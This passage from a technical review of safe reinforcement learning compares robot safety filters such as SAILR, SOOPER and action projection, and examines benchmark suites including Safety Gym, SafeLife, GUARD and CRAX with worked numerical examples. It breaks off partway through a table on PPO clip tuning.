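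An agent can also learn the check from data. A 2018 method by Dalal and colleagues learns a model of how actions affect the safety cost, then replaces an unsafe action with the closest one the model predicts is safe. If full speed would bring the robot within 12 centimetres of a hazard and the minimum is 20, the method reduces the speed until the predicted distance is 20. Wagener and colleagues point out that many such methods assume a safe next state will always offer another safe action. This assumption fails when a robot is already going too fast to stop.

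A person can do the checking instead, as in a 2017 study by Saunders and colleagues. People can recognise dangers that nobody has described in a formal model, but they are slow. If the wheeled robot made 20 decisions per second, someone would have to watch for about 139 hours to cover ten million training steps. A program trained to copy the person's decisions could take over, but it could make mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

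Recovery RL, a 2021 method, learns to estimate the risk that an action will eventually lead to failure. When the estimated risk is too high, a separate recovery policy takes control. The estimate accounts for failures beyond the next step, but learning it requires examples of failures or near-failures.

### SAILR: ending the episode at each intervention

Wagener and colleagues argue that a fixed limit on risk can be too cautious, because the fallback policy may be no safer than the action it replaces. Their method, SAILR, compares the two. With R(s, a) as the estimated probability of failure if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the fallback policy, the filter intervenes when

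R(s, a) − R(s, fallback action) > η

The invented example below uses η = 0.05 and a fallback policy that brakes.

| Situation | Risk of proposed action | Risk of braking | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Robot carries out the action |
| Near a ledge | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 | Robot brakes |
| Already sliding off the ledge | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.01 | Robot carries out the action |

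A filter that blocked every action with a risk above 0.10 would also intervene in the last case, although braking hardly helps there.

When SAILR intervenes, the fallback policy brings the robot to safety, but in the data the agent learns from, the episode ends there with a reward of −1. Normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, so if the robot could have earned another 20 in the episode, the intervention lowers its total reward by 21. An unconstrained algorithm such as PPO can then learn to avoid interventions.

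This is meant to make the policy safe after someone removes the filter. If η is zero and the risk estimates are right, Wagener and colleagues prove that the final policy's probability of failure is at most

fallback policy's probability of failure + ε

where ε is how far the policy falls short of the best possible score on the shortened episodes. The agent may lose some return because the filter keeps it away from certain actions. If P is the probability that the best safe policy would trigger an intervention, the loss in return is at most 2P ÷ (1 − γ) + ε. With γ = 0.99 and P = 0.01, the first term is 2, out of a maximum possible return of 100.

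The safety guarantee weakens quickly as η rises, because η adds η ÷ (1 − γ) to the bound on the failure probability. With γ = 0.99, an η of 0.0001 adds 0.01, but the example's η of 0.05 adds 5. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the bound then provides no guarantee.

### Policies that are safe only with the filter attached

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a simulated half-cheetah, a two-legged robot that is rewarded for running forward and must keep one part of its body within a set height range. They tried a simple filter that predicted the height after the proposed action and another that planned several steps ahead. Both filters led to orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than CPO and two methods that adjust a penalty.

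The simple filter had no violations in training, but the policies trained with it were consistently unsafe when run without it. The policies trained with the planning filter were consistently safe. A researcher who looked only at training would have preferred the simple filter.

Wagener and colleagues think the simple filter probably left the robot in states where every action would trigger an intervention. Suppose the robot can sprint for 50 steps, earning 0.9 per step, before it reaches such a state. It earns 45, loses 1 for the intervention and finishes with 44. If running slowly for 100 steps earns only 30, sprinting is the better policy. If an acceptable action were always available, the robot could switch to it at the last moment and avoid the penalty, so the best policy would never trigger the filter.

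A policy that depends on its filter is a problem only if the filter is unavailable after training, for example because it needs heavy computation or a person watching. In that case, the filter and the policy need separate tests, because the number of violations during training measures the safety of the two together.

### SOOPER: handing over before the budget runs out

SOOPER, the 2026 method by Wendl and colleagues, also uses a fallback policy, which they call the prior policy. This policy is safe but may be slow. It comes from a simulator or recorded data, and the agent's task is to improve on it.

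At each step, SOOPER adds up the cost the robot has already incurred in the episode and a pessimistic prediction of what is still to come:

cost so far + Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the predicted cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy for the rest of the episode. It includes an extra amount at every step for the model's uncertainty. If the sum is below the cost limit d, which is 25 in this invented example, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, the prior policy acts instead. The formal version gives later costs less weight, which the example ignores.

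| Step | Cost so far | Predicted further cost | Extra for uncertainty | Sum | Who acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 21 | Learning policy |
| 401 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 24 | Learning policy |
| 402 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 27 | Prior policy |

The handover at step 402 comes in time because the check at step 401 established that the robot's expected total cost would be at most 24 if it took one more action and then followed the prior policy. The robot starts a risky manoeuvre only after a check shows that it could switch to the prior policy afterwards and keep its expected total cost within the limit.

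If more data reduces the extra amount at step 402 from 6 to 2, the sum is 23 and the filter allows the same action. The filter therefore becomes less strict as the model improves.

### What the agent learns from a handover

The agent practises in its learned model. As in SAILR, a practice episode ends when the sum would reach the limit. The final reward is a cautious estimate of the return the prior policy would earn from that point, rather than SAILR's −1.

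Suppose the robot earns 5 on a shortcut before the prior policy takes over and earns another 6, for a total of 11. If a different route earns 14 without a takeover, the agent learns to take that route. If the best route without a takeover earns only 9, the agent keeps using the shortcut and relies on the prior policy to finish the episode. SOOPER therefore doesn't always train the agent to do without the prior policy, and Wendl and colleagues measured its results with that policy still available.

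In the model, the agent also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model's predictions are uncertain. Unlike ActSafe, SOOPER explores while it pursues the reward, so Wendl and colleagues could bound the total return lost during training as well as the quality of the final policy.

### What the SOOPER theorem assumes

Wendl and colleagues' proof that every episode's policy meets the expected-cost limit, with high probability, needs more than a safe prior policy, reliable error margins and known Lipschitz constants. It also assumes that:

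- Random disturbances to the robot's movement follow a normal distribution with the same variance everywhere.
- The robot's movements are regular enough for the agent to generalise from limited data, and the designer knows a bound on their complexity.

The proof also needs a large allowance for uncertainty. The designer multiplies the model's uncertainty at each step by

λ = C × γ ÷ (1 − γ) × (1 + √n) × β ÷ σ

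Here n is the number of state variables, β sets the width of the error margins, σ is the standard deviation of the disturbances, and C is an upper bound on the cost of a step. With γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 1, λ is about 2,970. An uncertainty of 0.01 at one step would then add about 30 to the predicted cost, which is more than the budget of 25. A robot that followed the theorem exactly could spend a long time under the prior policy before its model was accurate enough for it to do anything else.

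Like ActSafe, the practical version of SOOPER measures uncertainty by how much several networks disagree, so the evidence that it is safe comes from experiments.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

In the main simulated tests, Wendl and colleagues trained a prior policy in one version of each environment, then continued training in another version with different dynamics. They compared SOOPER with SAILR and two standard constrained methods. All four methods started from the same prior policy, and each experiment used five seeds.

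| Test | Where the prior policy came from | Result for SOOPER |
|---|---|---|
| Five control tasks | Simulator with different dynamics | Within the limit throughout training on all five |
| Swinging up a pole, seen through a camera | Simulator with different dynamics | Within the limit, with nearly the best possible return |
| Safety Gym goal task | 2 million recorded steps | Within the limit, with a higher return than the other methods |
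| Real race car | Simulator based on physics | Within the limit throughout training, with about twice the prior policy's reward |

On each of the five control tasks, SOOPER performed about as well as, or better than, every other method that met the limit. Wendl and colleagues reported the highest cost recorded at any time in training, which is a stricter measure of safety than an average over the run. But each recorded cost was normally an average of 128 episodes, so a few very unsafe episodes could go unnoticed. The Safety Gym result also leaves out any harm done while collecting the 2 million recorded steps.

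The race car is the most important test because the agent learned on a physical machine. The remote-controlled car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The agent had to make 60 decisions a second and cope with delays in the car's motors and position measurements. Across five training runs, the average cost stayed within the limit while the reward roughly doubled.

This is good evidence that a deep reinforcement learning agent can improve on a real robot without exceeding its safety limit, but it comes from only one car on one course. An external motion-capture system also tracked the car's position, which would not be possible on an ordinary road.

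### Can a filter leave the best return unchanged?

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not reduce the reward the agent can eventually get if it is permissive enough, although many researchers expect filters to do so.

They define safety more strictly than an expected-cost limit does, since the robot must never enter a failure state. Call a state secure if some policy could keep the robot safe from there forever. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is secure. A perfect filter φ then has two properties:

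- It always produces a safe action, whatever the policy proposes.
- It leaves every safe action unchanged: φ(s, a) = a.

Suppose a robot can choose any speed up to 10, and speeds up to 6 are safe. A speed of 5 earns the highest safe return, 12. The filter replaces any proposed speed above 6 with a speed of 3. The robot therefore always drives at a safe speed, and the policy can still choose any safe speed, so the best safe return is still 12. If the filter were too strict and replaced every speed above 4, the robot could never drive at 5, and the best return might be only 10.

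Oh and colleagues apply this argument to whole sequences of actions. They show that the best policy in the filtered environment, when used with the same filter, gets as much reward as the best policy that never fails. An algorithm that converges to the best policy in ordinary environments also does so in the filtered one if it explores enough there.

The result holds only if training starts in secure states, the environment and the filter don't change, the agent keeps using the filter after training, and disturbances are bounded. The SOOPER proof covers a different kind of system, with normally distributed disturbances. These have no upper limit, so there would always be a tiny chance that one would push the system into a failure state, and no action would count as safe.

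### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or a wall. In the other, it had to drive quickly around a circle without crossing a wall.

They first trained a fallback policy and a network that estimated whether each state was safe. They then used these to build two approximations of the perfect filter. The value-based filter relied on the network's estimate. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It accepted the action if the car could come almost to a stop without an accident.

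| Method | Violations during task training | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | None in five seeds on either task | Similar to other methods on the goal task, highest on the circle task |
| Value-based filter | Some, but fewer than without a filter | Similar to training without a filter |
| No filter, but episodes end after a violation | More than with either filter | Similar to the value-based filter |
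| CPO | More than with either filter | Low at first, later similar to training without a filter |

On the circle task, the rollout-based filter also made learning faster. High speed earns more reward there but makes hitting the wall more likely, so the filter kept the agent from wasting time on crashes. On the goal task, many direct routes were already safe, so the filter helped less.

Training was limited to 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task, but training the fallback policy took another 2 million steps. The violation counts exclude those 2 million steps, even though most of the harm could happen during them if someone trained the fallback policy on a real car.

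### Action aliasing

A safety filter can make the best policy hard to find even when it still allows that policy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues study filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Such a filter can turn many different proposed actions into the same action, which they call action aliasing.

Suppose the safe motor settings go up to 0.4 and the best is 0.3.

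| Proposed setting | Setting carried out | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 8 |

If an agent proposes 0.8, changing to 0.75 or 0.6 doesn't improve its return, because all three bring a return of 8. Many algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of the estimated return, and here the slope is zero. The agent can get stuck above 0.4 even though a better setting is nearby.

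The effect depends on how the designer connects the filter to the policy. If the filter is part of the environment, the agent has to learn the flat region from data, and errors in its estimates may by chance create a slope that leads it out. If the filter is part of the policy, the algorithm calculates the slope through the filter, and the component of that slope that would move the proposal back towards the safe settings is exactly zero.

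Markgraf and colleagues compared the two arrangements on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. They trained each combination seven times. With TD3, which learns a policy without built-in randomness, the filter worked clearly better as part of the environment than inside the policy, where several runs never converged. The pendulum task was the only exception. With A2C, whose policy includes randomness, the two arrangements gave the same results, as the theory predicted.

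A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes an action:

penalty = w × (proposed action − action carried out)²

With w = 1, a proposal of 0.8 now receives a penalty of 0.16 and a proposal of 0.6 receives 0.04, which encourages the agent to move towards the safe settings. The penalty doesn't necessarily reduce the best possible return, because the agent can avoid it by proposing a safe action.

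This remedy, or a similar one, improved TD3 on all four tasks when the filter was inside the policy. With it, that arrangement matched or exceeded the other but needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time. These comparisons use the best of four values of w for each method. On the pendulum, larger penalties in the environment could make the results much worse. Penalties also slightly reduced A2C's return in the obstacle task, where the best route runs close to the obstacles, possibly because random variation in the proposals made the penalty harder to avoid.

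### Do the two results conflict?

The results are compatible. Oh and colleagues show that a good filter does not lower the best achievable return, and that an algorithm that converges can still reach it. Markgraf and colleagues show why a practical algorithm may learn slowly or fail to converge. They also prove that both of their arrangements have the same best return, which is consistent with the claim that learning is the difficulty.

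In the motor example, the filter leaves the best setting of 0.3 available. An algorithm that keeps trying every setting will eventually find it, but one that only follows the slope from 0.8 may never reach it. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to later work, so a designer cannot use their theorem to predict how many steps a filtered agent will need.

Their practical advice does differ. Oh and colleagues argue that the policy can learn without knowing that the filter exists, and their experiments with one algorithm support this. The experiments by Markgraf and colleagues suggest that it often helps to tell the agent when the filter has intervened. The methods in this section do so in different ways:

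| Method | What the agent learns from an intervention | Use after training |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Only the result of the replacement action | With the filter |
| Markgraf and colleagues, with penalty | The result, minus a penalty for the size of the change | With the filter |
| SAILR | The episode ends with a reward of −1 | Without the filter |
| SOOPER | The practice episode ends with the prior policy's estimated return | With the prior policy |

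A designer who plans to keep a permissive filter could start without a penalty and add one if learning stalls. If the filter will not be available later, the agent has to learn to avoid interventions.

### Filters that work from camera images

Most formal checks require the positions of the robot and the hazards. A simulator can provide these exactly, but a real robot may have only a camera. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural network to locate the safety-relevant objects in each image. A formally verified program then checks the proposed action against those positions. If the action is unsafe, the program replaces it with a safe one chosen at random. The policy receives the whole image, so the designer doesn't have to label objects that matter only for the reward.

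One of their examples is a vehicle approaching an obstacle. Before it accelerates, it has to be able to brake in time after the next decision. The required distance is

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)² ÷ 2B + e

where v is the speed, a the acceleration, T the time until the next decision, B the braking strength and e the margin for errors in the positions. At 2 metres per second, with a = 1, T = 0.5 and B = 2, the vehicle needs about 2.69 metres plus the margin. If the camera shows a distance of 2.8 metres and the margin is 0.2, the filter blocks the acceleration. With perfect positions, it would allow it.

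Hunt and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe if the position errors never exceed a known bound, the model of movement is correct, and every state the agent can reach by safe actions offers another safe action. In their tests, the agent entered no unsafe states in four simulated environments, including cruise control and a goal task similar to those in Safety Gym.

Hunt and colleagues trained the object detector on artificial images, made by pasting one picture of each object onto a background. This was enough because the environments looked simple. On a real street, the detector might miss a pedestrian in the dark, and a margin of 20 centimetres would not cover that error. A fixed error bound on every detection is a strong requirement for a neural network, although Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems.

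The more recent camera test of SOOPER did not use explicit object positions. An image network that Wendl and colleagues had trained beforehand turned three small greyscale images into a list of features, and the agent learned to predict the features and the cost. This requires less knowledge about the objects, but it is hard to say how wrong the features might be. The test also used only a simulated cart and pole.

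### Wrong predictions and filters that are too strict

Small errors in the check can add up over a long episode. In SAILR's guarantee, an error of δ in the estimated risk can raise the bound on the failure probability by (1 + γ)δ ÷ (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of one tenth of a percentage point raises it by about 20 percentage points. This worst case assumes that the errors keep favouring dangerous actions. When Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR with deliberately inaccurate models, it still had far fewer violations than the methods without its filter.

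A larger margin protects against wrong predictions, but it can also make the filter block the best safe actions. Longer training doesn't help in that case, because the robot never carries those actions out. SOOPER reduces this problem by updating its predictions, which SAILR also allows. But the theorem by Oh and colleagues applies only if the filter stays fixed while the policy is learning.

Filters also need tuning. Oh and colleagues ran their experiment with several thresholds for their value-based filter and kept the one with the highest return and the fewest violations. On a real car, the trials with too loose a threshold would have caused accidents.

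## What do existing task suites test, and what have they found?

Many of the experiments in the last three sections used Safety Gym or a suite developed from it. The tasks in a suite limit what its results can show. For example, if a robot only has to keep out of circles on the floor, we learn little about how it would handle fragile objects.

Earlier sections discussed Safety Gym and CRAX. *SafeLife*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, is a grid-based game in which an agent has to finish a task without damaging its surroundings. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extended Safety Gym with more robots, tasks and hazards.

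| | Safety Gym (2019) | SafeLife | GUARD (2023) | CRAX (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Robots moving around an arena | Patterns of cells on a grid | Walking, driving and flying robots, and robot arms | Robots moving around an arena or walking, and a robot arm |
| Observations | Robot's sensors and simulated lidar | Game grid | Robot's sensors | Robot's sensors and simulated lidar, or camera images |
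| Type of cost | 1 for each step with an unsafe event | Share of existing patterns disrupted, hidden from the agent | Cost for touching or entering hazards | Cost for hazards, speed, height, forbidden footfalls or leaving an area |
| Standard prior knowledge | None | None | None | None |
| Safety during learning scored? | Yes, by cost rate | No | Yes, by cost rate | Yes, for four methods |
| Separate test tasks? | No, but layouts are random | Yes, 100 fixed levels per task type | No | No |

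SafeLife is the only one of the four suites with separate test levels, but its score doesn't include anything that happens in training. The other three measure safety during learning but test agents on the same kinds of layout they trained on.

The next table lists several suites that cover other domains, with a limitation that other researchers have pointed out in each. Most of these researchers were presenting their own suite, so they had a reason to stress the weaknesses of earlier ones.

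| Suite | Domain | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds (2017) | Small two-dimensional grids | Only one environment for safe exploration (Ray and colleagues) |
| safe-control-gym (2022) | Balancing a pole on a cart, flying a simple quadrotor | Very simple movement (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (2022) | Navigation | Few types of robot (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Safety-Gymnasium (2023) | Navigation, walking and handling objects | Few options for walking robots (Zhao and colleagues) |
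| HASARD (2025) | A first-person shooter game seen through images | No realistic 3D physics (Tomilin and colleagues) |
| SafeOR-Gym (2025) | Planning problems from operations research | No 3D physics (Tomilin and colleagues) |

Zhao and colleagues also list the work behind the 2020 Real-World RL suite among earlier benchmarks that they consider not comprehensive enough. DSRL, which Keswani and colleagues used to test FOCAL, is a collection of recordings, so it can test safety at deployment but not during learning.

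### Safety Gym in detail

Safety Gym, the model for many later suites, has three robots. Point moves on a flat surface, with one control for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Car, the wheeled robot from earlier sections, must coordinate two wheels to drive straight or turn. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it must learn to walk before it can do anything else.

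Each robot has three tasks. In Goal, it drives to a series of target circles. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is lit. In Push, it moves a box into a target circle.

Five kinds of object can bring a cost:

- Hazards are danger areas that the robot can drive through.
- Vases are light blocks that the robot must not touch or move.
- Pillars are fixed obstacles.
- Buttons bring a cost if the robot presses the wrong one.
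- Gremlins are moving objects that the robot has to avoid.

Each combination of robot and task has three levels. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe, so researchers can use its nine environments to check whether an agent can learn the task at all. Level 1 adds some unsafe objects, and level 2 adds many more. These two levels make up the 18 constrained environments.

Ray and colleagues randomized the layout in every episode and did not reserve any layouts for testing, although their software allows this. Their results therefore show how well an agent handles new arrangements of familiar objects, but not how it handles an unfamiliar kind of hazard.

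The sensors also make the task easier than it would be for a real robot. Each simulated lidar detects only one kind of object, so the agent gets separate readings for hazards and vases and never has to identify dangerous objects from a camera image.

Ray and colleagues compared methods by final return, final cost and cost rate. They divided the return and cost rate by those of plain PPO. For violation, they divided the final policy's excess over the cost limit by PPO's excess. TRPO, an older relative of PPO, also ignores costs. The results are averages over all 18 environments, with three seeds in each:

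| Method | Return | Final violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

PPO-Lagrangian cut PPO's cost rate by about three quarters and nearly eliminated its final violation, but it also cut the return by about three quarters. CPO kept most of the return but also much of the unsafe behavior. Because Ray and colleagues rank any agent that meets the cost limit above any that doesn't, they judged the Lagrangian methods better.

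These averages hide large differences between robots.

| Robot | PPO-Lagrangian: return | PPO-Lagrangian: cost rate | CPO: return | CPO: cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.348 | 0.278 | 1.005 | 0.514 |
| Car | 0.373 | 0.238 | 0.794 | 0.545 |
| Doggo | 0.0 | 0.218 | 0.552 | 0.878 |

PPO-Lagrangian's overall return of 0.24 combines moderate success on two robots with complete failure on the third, Doggo. CPO learned to use Doggo, but its final policies there exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO's did. PPO-Lagrangian's return also fell from 0.354 on level 1 to 0.126 on level 2.

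Researchers who use only part of the suite can therefore get quite different results. Ray and colleagues recommend six environments for those with limited computing power, of which only one uses Doggo and only one is at level 2. PPO-Lagrangian's return on these six is 0.38, more than 50% higher than on the full suite.

Some design choices affect which methods do well. The experiments assigned a cost of 1 to any step with an unsafe event, so hitting two vases at once counted the same as brushing against one. Safety Gym can report a separate cost for each kind of object, but the published comparison did not use these separate costs. Ray and colleagues warn that methods that alter individual actions, such as safety filters, can be sensitive to how the actions are expressed as numbers. They say they do not know whether the representation they chose is the best one.

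### SafeLife and hidden side effects

Safety Gym gives the agent the same cost signal that researchers use to judge it. Partnership on AI's SafeLife tests whether an agent can avoid damage it was never told about. The agent's task is to add cells to marked squares, remove red cells, or reach an exit. Each level also contains patterns of green cells, which the agent can destroy without losing reward. After training, researchers measure how many of these patterns the agent disrupted. AI Safety Gridworlds similarly gives the agent a visible reward and uses a hidden measure of whether it reached its objective safely.

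SafeLife combines the results in one score:

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − steps ÷ 1,000) − 200 × side effects

Reward is the fraction of the available reward the agent obtained, and side effects is the average share of existing patterns it disrupted. An agent that gets 0.8 of the reward in 400 steps and disrupts 15 per cent of the patterns scores 60 + 15 − 30 = 45. A second agent that gets 0.5 of the reward in the same time but disrupts nothing scores higher, at 37.5 + 15 = 52.5. An agent that does nothing scores zero. The weights are a choice, and Partnership on AI acknowledges that there are many other ways to combine performance and safety.

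Designers may penalise side effects during training, but the penalty has to apply to every type of cell, because penalising only damage to green cells would reveal which side effects are tested. The simplest rule is to penalise every change in the environment, but this can backfire. Some levels contain yellow "spawners" that constantly produce new patterns. An agent penalised for every change may destroy the spawners to prevent further changes, which is itself a lasting side effect.

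Each training level appears only once. After training, the agent plays 100 fixed test levels ten times each. People can score in the low to mid 90s with some practice, and according to the project's undated benchmark page, trained humans do much better than trained agents.

The hidden measure makes SafeLife a poor fit for most of the methods in this field. Lagrangian methods and CPO need a cost at every step, so the designer would have to invent one for SafeLife, and the result would depend partly on how well it matched the hidden measure.

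### Is GUARD general?

GUARD (Generalized Unified SAfe Reinforcement Learning Development Benchmark) has 72 ready-made tests. Zhao and colleagues call it "generalized" because the tests combine 11 robots, seven tasks and eight kinds of constraint.

GUARD offers a wider choice of robots than Safety Gym, adding a swimmer, a four-legged ant, a two-legged walker, a humanoid, a one-legged hopper, a drone and two robot arms. In the new Chase task, the robot follows targets that move away from it, and in Defense, it keeps moving targets out of a protected circle. The new constraints include "ghosts", danger areas that move slowly towards the robot. Some tasks and hazards also have three-dimensional versions, which the drone and arms need.

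Still, nearly every test involves moving to the right place while avoiding certain objects or areas. Real machines also have limits on force, temperature and speed, so Zhao and colleagues go too far when they describe GUARD's constraints as comprehensively covering the safety requirements of real-world applications. They acknowledge that GUARD focuses mainly on locomotion, and they list speed control and tasks with a lot of physical contact as future work.

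GUARD covers a narrower range of algorithms than of robots. It lists eight safe methods, but one of them is TRPO, which ignores costs. All eight are on-policy and model-free, so the suite's published results provide no evidence about methods that reuse stored data from past accidents or learn a model of the environment.

GUARD makes the comparison between methods fairer in one respect, because every method uses TRPO as its base, with the same network and learning rate. Differences in the results should therefore come mainly from how each method handles safety. However, two methods that correct individual actions spend the first third of training without constraints to collect data about danger, which would be unacceptable on a real robot that needs to be safe while it learns.

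Zhao and colleagues set the cost limit at zero, which CPO, its variant PCPO and the Lagrangian methods struggled to meet. The ranking of the methods is otherwise unclear. In their overview, they describe the two action-correcting methods as better at reducing cost than the others, but in a later comparison of four tests, they rank Lagrangian methods safest and the action-correcting methods last. The type of robot may explain part of the conflict. Action correction did well on the robot arms, where Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward, but badly on the ant, whose movements are harder to predict.

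GUARD also found that most methods' costs fell relative to TRPO's when ghosts replaced fixed danger areas. This doesn't necessarily mean the methods became safer, because TRPO's own cost rose. For example, if TRPO's cost rises from 50 to 100 and a safe method's cost rises from 25 to 40, the relative cost falls from 0.5 to 0.4 even though the safe method causes more violations than before.

### Is Safety-Gymnasium unified?

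Safety-Gymnasium calls itself "a unified safe reinforcement learning benchmark" and brings many tasks together under a common interface. Tomilin and colleagues describe it as the most widely used benchmark for safe reinforcement learning with continuous control. However, researchers who use the same interface may still apply different rules.

Oh and colleagues used Safety-Gymnasium to train a car that must never fail. They gave the agent a safety filter and saw no violations with one of their two designs. Tomilin and colleagues used the same suite to train an ant with PPO-Lagrangian, without a filter and with a cost limit of 25 per episode. Both are reasonable uses of the suite, but their results cannot be ranked together because the agents had different requirements and prior knowledge.

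The software also affects results. Tomilin and colleagues rebuilt Safety-Gymnasium's ant task in CRAX, with the same robot, speed limit and cost limit, and trained agents in both suites for two million steps with ten seeds. Both versions ended with a reward of about 3,000 and a cost that fluctuated around 25. But the CRAX version levelled off after about 1 million steps, compared with 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, and exceeded the cost limit by less. The two suites calculate contacts differently and use different versions of PPO. If such details can nearly double the number of steps, researchers cannot compare the sample efficiency of two methods using one number from each suite.

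### CRAX and the state of evidence in 2026

Tomilin and colleagues built CRAX mainly for speed. It runs both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor and reached 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium on three shared tasks. The full comparison took two weeks on one processor, and they estimate it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

The eight tasks in the comparison each have three levels. Most levels change one main feature of the task:

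| Task | What the agent does | What changes from level 1 to level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | Reaches goals among hazards | From 12 hazards to 20, some of them solid |
| Point Push | Pushes a block to a goal among hazards | The goal starts to move |
| Point Circle | Circles around a fixed point inside a boundary | The area shrinks and hazards appear |
| Humanoid Velocity | Moves forward under a speed limit | The limit falls by half |
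| Humanoid Height | Moves forward under a low ceiling | The ceiling falls from 1.3 to 1.0 metres |
| Spider Lift | Walks on six legs with some feet off the ground | From two raised feet to four |
| Walker Pathway | Walks without stepping on hazards | The largest gap between hazards falls from 6 to 2 metres |
| Reacher Reach | Reaches a target with a two-part arm | From 4 hazards to 10 |

They tested plain PPO and seven safe methods, with 500 million steps and ten seeds each. PPOCost subtracts the cost, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the reward. CRPO improves the reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and reduces the cost otherwise. The other five appeared in earlier sections. A method counted as safe on a task if its average final cost was below 25, and the safe method with the highest reward won the task.

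| Method | Wins out of 24 | Safe out of 24 | Highest final cost on any task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 | 3 | 1,244.7 |
| PPOCost | 1 | 12 | 418.0 |
| PPOLag | 2 | 23 | 25.3 |
| PPOPID | 1 | 19 | 26.5 |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 6 | 480.5 |
| P3O | 8 | 17 | 29.0 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 20 | 32.5 |
| CRPO | 3 | 14 | 36.3 |

No method was best in every case. PPOLag was safe in 96 per cent of cases but rarely had the highest reward. P3O had the highest reward most often but was safe in only 71 per cent of cases.

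The last column shows that these percentages exaggerate some differences. All seven of P3O's failures had costs between 25.2 and 29.0, whereas PPOSauté's costs reached 480, but the percentages count both simply as unsafe. With Lagrangian methods, the cost tends to settle at the limit, so chance partly decides whether it ends at 24.9 or 25.1. If any cost up to 28 counted as safe, PPOLag and PPOPID would be safe in all 24 cases, FOCOPS in 23, P3O in 22 and CRPO in 21, while PPOSauté would stay at 6.

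The same strict cut-off affects which algorithm wins. On the easiest level of Point Goal, FOCOPS earned a higher reward than PPOLag (37.2 versus 34.3), but PPOLag won because its cost was 24.9 and that of FOCOPS was 25.1.

A method can also win with a very low reward or without considering cost. P3O won the hardest level of Spider Lift with a reward of 0.1, compared with 15.6 for plain PPO. The other methods that met the cost limit earned nothing, presumably because the spider hardly walked. PPOLag's 96 per cent also includes this task. Plain PPO, which ignores cost, won two cases because its usual way of moving happened to stay within the limit.

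Tomilin and colleagues also varied the cost limit for PPOLag. Lowering it from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it, so a ranking at one limit may not hold at another. Agents that practised on easier levels first did better on the hardest levels of Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height, but not of Point Goal.

### Learning from camera images

In most CRAX experiments, the agent receives numbers such as joint angles and distances to hazards. On the easiest levels, Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO, PPOLag, P3O and FOCOPS with 64×64-pixel images, taken either from the robot or from outside it.

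On five of the eight tasks, none of the four methods learned anything useful. Even plain PPO failed, so the difficulty there was learning the task at all. On the other three, every method earned less reward from images than from numbers, and even less when the camera was outside the robot. With the outside camera, no agent learned to push the block in Point Push. The constrained methods also had more trouble staying within the limit.

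Tomilin and colleagues conclude that learning safe policies from images remains largely unsolved, but their evidence covers only model-free methods. ActSafe, which learns a world model, did well from camera images in Safety Gym after five million steps, a hundredth of the number used in CRAX. The tasks were different, so a world model might not succeed in CRAX, but ActSafe's result is a reason not to extend the conclusion to all methods.

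### How much do seeds and tuning change the results?

To find out how many seeds a fair comparison needs, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each task. They measured uncertainty as half the width of the 95 per cent confidence interval, divided by the average score.

| Seeds | Average uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

Using more than five seeds reduced uncertainty only slightly, but the amount of uncertainty varied widely between tasks. With ten seeds, it was about 5 per cent on Point Goal and Point Circle and about 30 per cent on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. On the hardest tasks, it stayed near 30 per cent even with 20 seeds, because an occasional run failed to learn a useful policy.

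The Safety Gym results come from three seeds per environment. Averaging over 18 environments makes the overall results less noisy, so the large gap in return between CPO and PPO-Lagrangian is probably real. The smaller gap between PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian is less certain, and so is any ranking on a single task.

Tuning can change a ranking completely. In the main CRAX comparison, FOCOPS was well ahead on the easiest level of Point Push, with a reward of 64.3 against 26.6 for PPOLag. But PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O all use a general PPO setting called the clip, which limits how much one update can change the probability of an action. The main comparison used a clip of 0.3. Tomilin and colleagues compared this with a smaller clip in separate, shorter runs, with three seeds and 300 million steps:

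| Method | Reward with clip of 0.3 | Reward with clip of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
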